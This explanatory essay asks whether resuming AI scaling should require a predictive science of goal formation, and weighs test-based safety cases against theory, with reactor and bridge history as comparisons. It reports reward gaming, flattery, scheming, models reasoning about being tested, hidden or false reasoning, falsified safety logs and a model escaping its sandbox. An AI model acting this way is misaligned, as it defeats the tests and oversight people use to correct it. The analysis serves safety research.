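# A Predictive Science of AI Goal Formation as a Condition for Resuming Scaling

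## What the requirement says, and the background it assumes

A predictive science of AI goal formation would let a developer predict from an AI model's training plan, before training begins, what goals the finished model will have. Nobody has such a science yet. Some people who fear that humans could lose control of advanced AI want to make it a condition for resuming scaling.

The proposed requirement would apply if companies or governments had paused the training of more capable models because they doubted that the models' goals matched what people intended. On this view, the latest model's passing its safety tests should not be enough to justify resuming. Before the next training run, someone should be able to take its plan (the text, the tasks, the scoring and the starting model), forecast the dispositions that will result, and state how uncertain the forecast is. Reactor designers work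 in roughly this order, calculating how a core will behave before anyone loads the fuel.

"Goal" here means a trained model's stable disposition to bring about certain outcomes across many situations. It doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate this with the chess program Stockfish in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviews in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps and wins, whatever its opponent does, and in that sense it "wants" to win. Its programmers knew from the start that it would play to win, whereas the developers of a large language model have to find out what goals it has.

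### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) begins as a large network whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set at random. In pretraining, an algorithm feeds the network a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next word, and then adjusts each weight slightly to make the true next word more probable. According to Kraus, this involves billions of weights, trillions of words and months of computing. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, from a physics lecture to a scam letter, and has no particular task.

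In fine-tuning, developers narrow this down by training the model further on examples of the conduct they want, such as conversations in which an assistant answers clearly and declines to help with a crime. The method is much the same as before, but the developers use less text and select it more carefully.

Then comes reinforcement learning, where the model has no example to copy. It attempts a task, and a grader gives the attempt a score, the reward. The grader may be a person who presses a button, a program that checks whether some code runs, or another model. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In symbols, let θ stand for all the weights, x for a training task, y for the model's answer and r(x, y) for the reward. Reinforcement learning changes θ so as to raise

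J(θ) = the average of r(x, y) over the training tasks and the answers that the model gives to them.

No term in that expression stands for a goal. The developers choose the tasks, the grader and the starting model. The algorithm then finds weights that score well, and the model's goals are whatever dispositions those weights produce. An engineer can't write "be honest" directly into the weights. Some developers write long descriptions of the character they want a model to have, but these can only enter training as more text to learn from or as a standard for the grader to apply. Giving the finished model an instruction doesn't help either, because whether it follows instructions is one of the dispositions that training produces.

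Yudkowsky and Soares sum this up by calling AI systems "grown, not crafted", and compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour. They also compare AI training with natural selection. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could stop it, look at the results, add a clever test case and change course. The objection is fair, and developers do all of these things. But these corrections come after a disposition has shown itself, and the requirement is for knowledge beforehand. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes current practice as guess-and-check, in which developers train first and evaluate afterwards. Goodfire sells tools for reading the inner workings of models, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism. It does grant one exception, scaling laws, which are simple formulas that relate a property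 of a model to its size, data or computing power. Developers use them to forecast how well a planned model will predict text, which is different from forecasting what it will pursue.

### Two goals, one reward

The reward alone does not settle which goal a model ends up with. For example, if a model gives advice and the user grades it by pressing thumbs-up (reward 1) or thumbs-down (reward 0), the model could do well with the goal of helping the user or with the goal of getting the user to press thumbs-up. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this pair of goals in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book.

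Now suppose that every user in training asks for something where the correct answer is also the one they want: a repaired spreadsheet formula, or a recipe scaled up to eight people. A model with the helping goal and a model with the approval goal give the same answers, so they receive the same rewards and have the same J. After release, a user shares a business plan that will lose them their savings, hoping to hear that it is brilliant. The helping model points out the flaw in the plan, while the approval model praises it. The developers could not have told which model they had built, even by reading every answer and score from training.

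Real training is messier than this. Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots that flatter their users, even users on the edge of psychosis, as a sign that today's models have acquired something like the approval goal. They also mention that training often rewarded flattery. If it did, the two goals were not tied. The approval goal scored higher, and reinforcement learning worked as the formula describes. A model can therefore get the wrong goal in two ways, which call for different forecasts. If the grader is biased, forecasters need to know what it actually rewards, not what the developers hoped it would reward. If two goals earn the same reward, something else has to determine which one the model acquires, perhaps a leaning it already had from pretraining, or the fact that one disposition takes a smaller change to the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the explanation based on smaller changes.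 They say that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, tends to produce whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They offer this as a general tendency, with no way to calculate which mechanism that will be in a given run.

The approval goal is a simple case of reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader will score highly rather than what its developers or users want. The business plan raises a question of generalisation, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that were not in the training.

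A model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The approval model would be scheming in a mild form if it could tell tests from real conversations and gave frank advice in tests so that its developers would release it. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, uses the word only for a more serious case, in which an AI misleads or sabotages the people checking it as part of a strategy for gaining power. Scheming in either sense is a particular problem for anyone who relies on tests, because the model's good results are then part of the deception.

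### How much science, exactly?

People who want more science before more scaling differ on how much they require, and much of the disagreement about the requirement comes from treating these different versions as one.

The strictest version requires a full predictive theory. Soares comes closest to it in his 2023 essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He imagines regulators who license developers to increase a system's capabilities only if they have a "full detailed understanding" of it and a solid case that the step will not end in catastrophe. A team could demonstrate such understanding, he suggests, by hand-writing small programs that do what only trained networks could do before, or by predicting strange failures of a model before anyone had observed them. Yudkowsky shares his view, and in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*,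 another part of the book's supplement, the two contrast a mature field, which has theories of what will change as an AI gets smarter, with one whose members are "just measuring".

Soares's version, though, requires only a theory good enough to forecast the next step up in capability, not a complete account of artificial minds. He would license teams with competing, unfinished theories, and each licensed step would also test the theory behind it. This plan is his second choice, and he would rather humanity stop entirely and look for another route to a good future.

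A middle version requires a partial science of how behaviour generalises, with a record of correct forecasts. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls for "a mature science of AI generalization", meaning the ability to predict and control, very reliably, how a model will behave in situations too dangerous to use as tests. He would build it from mass experiments on behaviour and tools for looking inside models. This version does not require deriving a model's goals from its training plan alone. In the case of the adviser, researchers might train on recipes and spreadsheets, predict how the model will handle tax questions, check the prediction, and then do the same for medical questions and love letters. Success would give them some grounds for a forecast about the business plan. Carlsmith thinks that some element of stepping into the unknown may always remain. His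 essay is about when to trust a model with dangerous options, and using his answer as a rule for ending a pause is a natural extension of it.

The weakest version of the requirement would accept a safety case that rests mainly on tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the adviser, the developers would write several thousand awkward business plans, see how often the model flatters, fix what they find and keep monitoring after release. Developers who rely on evaluations and monitoring hold roughly this position, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the clearest example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He bases his confidence on careful training, on looking inside models, on tests and audits, and on developers who will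 hold a model back when something looks wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong" case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). That standard alone leaves open whether tests could meet it.

The versions overlap. Carlsmith also wants safety cases, and argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the law should require ones at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, certified by a neutral third party. A safety case can also contain a theory. The versions differ mainly in their grounds for extrapolating from tested situations to untested ones. The strict version relies on a theory, the middle version on a record of successful forecasts in similar extrapolations,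 and the weakest largely on the assumption that the untested situations resemble the tested ones.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Until recently this dispute was about hypothetical machines. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. These sources said the models have proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

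Two of the complaints in the report bear on goal formation. The first is that as models grow more capable, reinforcement learning makes them better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing safety guardrails when cheating raises the score. The second is that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written false reasoning for the people monitoring it. If the second is right, it weakens one of the main supports of a test-based safety case. But the sources are anonymous, and the report refers to "many employees" without giving a number, so it is better evidence of how worried the staff are than of what the models do. Neither company dismissed the worry in its reply. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's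 responsibility starts in training.

No general pause is in force, but individual companies have delayed training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, dates an OpenAI delay to September, after an internal model got past security safeguards and reached the internet. The two accounts may describe the same episode. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.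 Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Both companies intend to continue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, within limits on how far it may surpass people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed a way to set such limits. Probably no one could impose a general pause at present, either. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them.

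In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied to Amodei on 1 December that the best course is to halt AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very small will take many years, while Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

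## Why testing alone may not be enough

Whether Amodei's six weeks or Lifland's many years is closer to the mark depends partly on how much developers can learn from tests. Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares all doubt that good test results could, by themselves, justify trusting a very capable model. None of them sets out the reasons in exactly this form, but together they make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

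1. The situation that matters most is one in which a model has a real chance to take control from people, and nobody can stage that situation safely.
2. Two models that behave alike in every test can arrive at their answers in different ways, and may therefore behave differently elsewhere.
3. Capable models reason about whether and how people are testing them, so their conduct in a test may depend on its being a test.
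4. Confidence in such a model must therefore come from something that reaches beyond the tests.

A hostile model and a harmless one could produce the same test results. This concern does not assume that the model is hostile.

### The test nobody can run

Yudkowsky and Soares explain premise 1 by distinguishing the time before and after an AI could kill everyone and resist correction if it preferred to. Before that point, AI is too weak to do either, so researchers can try a method, watch it fail and try another. All the testing happens then, but the methods have to work afterwards. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from their book's online supplement, they imagine making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. Someone could first test him as the mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the real post. The trial would reveal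 little about whether he would send the army to intimidate parliament, because he has never had that option.

Developers could try to trick the AI into believing that it has such an option. Carlsmith calls this a fake rogue option and grants that, if it worked in general, it would solve much of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick is not the AI that matters. They add that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Carlsmith has some hope for tools that would alter a model's internal picture of the world directly, but he doesn't think developers can count on them.

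Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". In his terms, an input is dangerous if it gives the model a real option of going rogue with catastrophic results. Developers can train and test a model only on safe inputs, but they need it to behave well on dangerous ones, where they can't recover from a failure. Carlsmith doesn't find this hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. And a model has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one.

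Five further difficulties make testing harder with AI. People may be unable to judge whether a model's conduct is good, or unable to produce good conduct even when they can judge it. Testers can't produce some harmless inputs. For example, nobody can yet show a model a world in which someone has cured cancer. The model may be working against its testers, and its internal workings are opaque. Fewer inputs are safe as models improve. For instance, a model that is good enough at hacking is no longer safe to run on ordinary computers.

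In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, attack the sharp line between before and after. They point to a long continuum between agents with no power and agents that could easily take over. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, because nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle ground, where people can observe problems and correct them. They argue that OpenAI made its models far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, watching what went wrong and patching it, without any grand solution to alignment.

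This reply does weaken the idea of a single dividing line between before and after. But even a gradual series of models includes a first one with a realistic chance of success, and people may not recognise it at the time. Problems will show up in intermediate models if they misbehave carelessly, but a model that waits to act until it expects to win would give its developers no earlier misbehaviour to correct.

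Carlsmith's position lies between the two. He expects many leaps to new kinds of dangerous input, each with no room for mistakes, but success at one leap is evidence about the next, and a trustworthy model can help researchers check its successor. He also rejects the idea that a model's goals must hold steady while it turns itself into a vastly superhuman intelligence. A model that escaped the lab to do that would already have gone rogue, so it is enough if the weaker model declines to escape. This leaves premise 1 with a more modest claim than the before-and-after version, that with each large increase in what models can do, there are some situations developers can't try out first.

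### Models that behave alike for different reasons

The adviser that wants to help and the adviser that wants a thumbs-up are an example of premise 2. More generally, let T be the set of inputs that developers test, and let f and g be two models. If f(x) = g(x) for every x in T, the tests can't distinguish the models, which may still differ on inputs outside T. More tests of the same kind give a better estimate of how often a model fails on that kind of input, but not on other kinds. The logic is beyond dispute, but people disagree about how much weight to give the mere possibility of a difference.

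Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many possible goals could lead an AI to act nicely, and that most of them would be bad for people in the end. Barnett and colleagues give this argument very little weight. They apply the same reasoning to a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot. They also argue more broadly that the case for doom is unfalsifiable, because it yields predictions about future superintelligence but none about today's systems, and its proponents count every friendly model as compatible with it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour such as blackmail in a test scenario and cheating on coding tasks, but to Barnett and colleagues this seems rare and all too human.

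They also think training is more predictable than the comparison with evolution suggests. Natural selection could act only on genomes, which don't record what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. They prefer to compare training with upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

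The cookie example exposes a gap in the argument, because premise 2 gives no probability that two models will diverge. But people trust the colleague because they have spent their lives among other people and know a great deal about why humans bring food to work. Developers don't have that knowledge about AI, and the proposal would require them to acquire it.

The charge of unfalsifiability applies to the forecast that superintelligence will kill everyone, but a condition on resuming scaling can rest on the weaker claim that nobody can yet predict what a training run will produce. A team could falsify that claim by repeatedly and correctly forecasting the dispositions of new models from their training plans. Supporters of the condition have more reason to worry about a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which describes a mature AI's preferences as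 "practically impossible to predict". If that is true for every training method, no developer could ever meet the condition.

Carlsmith partly concedes the critics' point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He argues that anyone who treats a model's bad conduct in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good conduct there as evidence that it is easier. He thinks today's models still behave fairly well in moderately new situations. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use outside their training data, and strange motives might be similarly tolerable. A model that follows instructions and refuses to seize power doesn't need to share human values exactly. Even so, Carlsmith regards relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives as extremely dangerous. On this evidence, premise 2 describes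 a possibility, and how much weight it deserves depends on whether we can find a specific reason for a model to act differently outside its tests.

### Models that reason about the test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, gives one such reason. It examines what models write about the people and programs checking them. A model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in front of it, much as a player in a tabletop game might use knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for this in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a task. They compared successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training.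 Many of the scenarios came from earlier joint work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

Over that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment scenarios. This share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming more broadly increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't account for the increase, since metagaming also rose in a scenario where the reasoning hardly changed in length. Incentives did affect how much the model talked about evaluation. In one question-and-answer test, such talk increased over training when the researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would. More recent training runs at OpenAI have shown a similar general rise in metagaming.

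The researchers then found the test results hard to interpret. They often couldn't tell whether the model thought it was being tested, because it used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" interchangeably. It also gradually came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever was overseeing it. When the researchers steered the model's internal activity along a direction meant to separate evaluation from deployment, its behavior improved in some tests and worsened in others.

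Behaviour did not necessarily improve as metagaming increased. In one scenario, the model privately answers a survey about the powers it would like, then must give a copy of its answers to a safety board that can refuse it those powers. The model wrote more about hidden checks as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started. A model that tries to please its grader can also guess wrong about what the grader wants.

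After OpenAI's later alignment training, misconduct fell from 95.2% of samples to 0.7% in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about its grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which, and they warn that training directly against metagaming might only teach a model to hide it. In the question-and-answer test, however, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%.

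None of this proves scheming. The two researchers found no villainous persona in the model's reasoning, and successful cheating in training remained very rare. They confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. Their findings support a limited form of premise 3, that part of what drives a model's behavior in a test may be absent elsewhere.

The same difficulty affects results from a much newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released in September, describes a test in which models attempted very hard hacking exercises. OpenAI planted a honeypot, an easier prize on a machine outside the assigned target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI had built this test after earlier models misbehaved during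 similar exercises, so the improvement illustrates well the process of observing and correcting that Barnett and colleagues describe.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. The objection has some force, but less than it first appears to, because OpenAI says most of that reasoning was about whether the task was impossible on purpose, and Sol attacked the honeypot even though its reasoning also touched on how the honeypot was built. Still, OpenAI suggests treating tests with metagaming much like tests that a model has already seen in training. It also warns that a clean record on two planted services does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

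Apollo Research tested Astra for three days in six scenarios. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But references to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of these references and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

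Bad results can mislead in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra through simulated hacking contests. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the setting was simulated, and the institute could not say how much this affected Astra's behavior.

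Perhaps the best answer to premise 3 is to make tests that resemble ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra, against 73 for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning mentioned evaluation. This makes it harder to explain Astra's improvement as good behavior put on for the testers. But the filter misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. Old coding tasks also contain no real opportunity to take control, so premise 1 is unaffected.

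### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its assignment.

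So alignment tests are useful, and they do catch the kind of problem the argument is about. But this doesn't refute any of the three premises, because failing a test is more informative than passing one. A model caught deceiving its testers has shown a bad disposition, while a model that passes may either lack that disposition or have concealed it.

If a model fails a test and developers keep retraining it until it passes, they may remove the disposition that caused the failure or only the signs of it. Carlsmith recommends keeping some detection methods out of training and using them only to check the result. Repeated checking can still favour models that hide their motives, but he expects this to happen more slowly than if developers trained against the detector.

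When OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models the week before, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont reports. Safeguards around a model can limit the damage it does, but a developer could add them without getting any better at predicting what goals the next training run would give the model. Jackson separately objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public.

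### What could reach beyond the tests

If tests can't give researchers enough confidence, a theory might, but Soares sees a difficulty with that too, which is the third obstacle in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. With a good enough theory of cognition, researchers could predict the state an AI's mind would enter if it saw a real opportunity to betray them. They could then induce a similar state in the lab and see what the AI did. But only the theory connects the lab state with the real one, so the first real opportunity is also the first real test of the theory. Soares warns that most theories fail on their first try in a new setting. Engineers do sometimes succeed on the first try, and Yudkowsky and Soares give the designers of space probes as an example.

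Yudkowsky and Soares tell a cautionary tale about Newtonian mechanics. Aliens offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if it fails. Scientists then discover Newton's laws, which pass one test after another, and ask permission to launch. But the laws break down near the speed of light, and almost the only warnings are small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of that drift, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any real regulator would.

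The tale is an objection to relying on tests, but it applies equally to a theory that has succeeded only on weaker systems. A predictive theory of goal formation would satisfy the argument's conclusion only if there were good reason to think it would still hold for the next, more capable model. Soares's partial remedy is to keep the first critical uses of powerful AI as modest as possible, since an imperfect theory can be good enough for a modest task, as Newton's laws are for putting a satellite in orbit.

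Carlsmith seeks the missing confidence in behavioural science on a very large scale. Psychologists learn about people mostly from behaviour, through experiments that are slow, expensive and limited by ethics. With an AI, researchers can try an enormous range of safe inputs at computer speed and, when something alarming appears, vary one detail at a time to find the cause. They can then repeat the tests after every change to the training. He imagines a button that researchers could press whenever they alter anything, to see a summary of the model's behaviour. Other AIs would do much of the work. The aim is to build a theory from the data, with categories that predict an AI's behaviour the way "integrity" or "narcissism" helps to predict a person's.

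To show how this could justify a forecast, he supposes that a model never meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, during training or testing. The model can press a button to get extra computing power, which is useful for almost any task, but its developers train it not to. They leave fans of several other teams out of training, then test whether the model presses the button when it first meets them. If it doesn't, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

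This is more an easier way of meeting the conclusion than a rejection of it, since it relies on a record of successful forecasts instead of a full theory. But the method works only if the model isn't deliberately misleading the researchers, so premise 3 is relevant again. Carlsmith considers ruling out scheming the most difficult step and is very worried about it. Even if the model is honest, a first chance at real power may differ from a change of football team in ways that no safe experiment captures.

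He also separates giving a familiar model new options from making the model more capable. He expects the second to change its psychology more deeply and less predictably, and compares it to giving a kind, honest person an intelligence-enhancing drug before giving them the chance to kill and rob someone. Developers should therefore avoid doing both at once. They should increase a model's capabilities while it has access only to safe inputs, then study it again before exposing it to anything dangerous. Resumed scaling would be the second kind of change. If developers could keep the new model contained, they might reasonably restart training with less understanding than they would need before trusting it with dangerous options. But containment becomes harder to guarantee as models become more capable, because fewer inputs remain safe.

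## What theory contributed to bridges, reactors and medicines

Much of the requirement's appeal comes from the comparison with reactor design. But people have built many useful things, some of them dangerous, without a theory that predicted how those things would behave. Whether the reactor is a fair model for AI depends on what reactor builders knew in advance, what they had to find out by testing, and why other fields could manage with less theory.

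### The first reactor

Enrico Fermi's team started Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, on 2 December 1942 under the stands of a university stadium. It was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium embedded in it. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and two or three more neutrons. These may split other atoms, escape from the pile or be lost in some other material. The multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A pile that starts with N₀ neutrons therefore has, after n generations,

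N = N₀ × kⁿ

The reaction dies away when k is below 1, and when k is above 1 it keeps growing until something lowers k. In an example from the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, 1,000 neutrons with k = 1.002 become 1,105 after 50 generations.

Fermi needed to know whether a large pile would work before he had the materials for one. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) describes the small "exponential" piles he invented for this. His group put a neutron source near the bottom of a stack and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. Theory gave the rate at which they would thin out through leakage alone. If the measured rate was slower, a big enough pile of the same materials would have k above 1 and could sustain a reaction. The 1941 tests showed that even an infinite pile would not have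 sustained one, mainly because the graphite was impure. A small pile could not sustain a reaction even if a large one would, so the group needed the theory to learn this from the tests. Purer uranium oxide brought k up to 1.04 in August 1942, again for a pile of infinite size.

While building the real pile, the team left an indium foil near its centre every night and measured the foil's radioactivity, A, in the morning. According to Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), A rose from 1,940 counts a minute at layer 47 to 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. It is hard to tell from those numbers at which layer the reaction could sustain itself. Theory suggested plotting R²/A instead, where R is the pile's effective radius, because this quantity falls to zero at that layer. It was 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through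 the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi placed the critical point. The team stopped at layer 57. Nuclear engineers still use a similar method, as *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) notes.

### Where controllable growth ends

With every neutron absorber removed, the finished pile had a k of about 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. Uranium releases most of its neutrons immediately when it splits, and in a graphite pile such a "prompt" neutron takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. If all the neutrons were prompt, the reaction would double about every 1.2 seconds.

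But the fragments of split atoms release a few neutrons later. For uranium-235 this delayed share is 0.65%, and the half-lives involved range from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds, according to the training text *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*. A companion text, *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, uses 12.5 seconds as a typical generation time for delayed neutrons. The average generation then lasts

0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.082 s

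so the reaction doubles in about 95 seconds, some eighty times more slowly than with prompt neutrons alone. This average is a simplification, and Fermi's report gives a doubling time of about one minute. Either is slow enough for a person to control the pile by hand.

Delayed neutrons slow the growth only while the prompt ones cannot sustain the reaction by themselves, which they can once k reaches about 1.0065 (where k × 0.9935 = 1). Someone who had timed the pile at k = 1.0006 and assumed that generations always last 0.082 seconds would have expected a pile with k = 1.02 to double in about three seconds. It would actually double about every twentieth of a second, too fast for an operator to react.

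Fermi knew about this limit because colleagues had already measured the delayed neutrons. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, quotes their report of May 1942. They bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons from a cyclotron, switched the machine off and counted the neutrons that kept coming. They put the delayed share at 1.0%, give or take 0.2, well above the modern figure for uranium-235. The Smyth Report also says that a typical pile would be easy to control if k were only 1.01 with all the controls removed. By the modern figure, such a pile would already be past the limit. The theory correctly identified the danger but put the limit somewhat too high. This error did no harm because Chicago Pile-1 used less than a tenth of the true margin.

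The forecast of k had an error of similar size. Fermi concluded that estimates of k from the small piles were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004, roughly half of the controllable range. Another appendix of the Smyth Report, also on Atomic Archive, records that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates, which would have allowed for nearly twenty more layers. The one layer the team added past the critical point brought k to 1.0006, so ten or so more might have taken it past 1.0065 with the controls out. The team needed the theory to know what to measure, but its forecast was not accurate enough to build by, so they also needed the measurements.

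In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use this history to argue that understanding averted a disaster where inspectors and rulebooks would not have. But Fermi relied on both his remarkable grasp of the process and physical safeguards. Just after the control rod was pulled out its final foot, he announced that the recorder's trace would climb and not level off, as Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch* recounts. Two safety rods would also drop into the pile automatically if the neutron count rose too high, and any single cadmium strip could stop the reaction. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope of another emergency rod, and later recalled that he "felt silly as hell", according to Argonne National Laboratory.

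Yudkowsky and Soares grant that Fermi could have been wrong. As an example of theory failing, they give Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that released about three times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. Theory also had limits at Los Alamos, where the physicist Robert Serber told new arrivals in 1943 that the critical masses of bomb materials would "have to be determined by actual test". Such experiments killed Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946, though both men knew the physics of what they were handling.

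### Chernobyl

By 1986 reactor physics was a mature science. On 26 April that year, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down after a loss of electricity. Their reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away the heat. The water mostly absorbed neutrons, so when some of it boiled, k (the average number of further fissions each fission causes) rose, which increased the power and boiled more water. Designers of ordinary water-cooled reactors avoid this by using the water to slow the neutrons, so that boiling lowers k.

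The power had dropped far below the level planned for the test, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up and was keeping it low. To compensate, the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the returning rods pushed water out of the lower part of the core and briefly raised k there. Within seconds the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor.

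The physics behind this was already known. The designers knew how steam affected k, and Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the rod tips at another plant in 1983, but they had neither corrected the rods nor properly warned the operators. The operators had switched off some of the protection systems to run the test. A theory of goal formation could fail in the same way if the people who run the training never received warnings based on it, or were in too much of a hurry to act on them.

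### Bridges

For most of history bridge builders had very little theory. Andrea Palladio's treatise on architecture, published in 1570, advised making the piers of a stone bridge between a sixth and a quarter as thick as the span of the arch. Masons built by rules like this for centuries, and many of their bridges still stand. The structural engineer Jacques Heyman later explained why the rules worked. The stresses in a stone arch are usually far below what would crush the stone, so whether the arch stands depends mainly on its shape. An arch that is well proportioned at one size will therefore generally stand at a larger size too.

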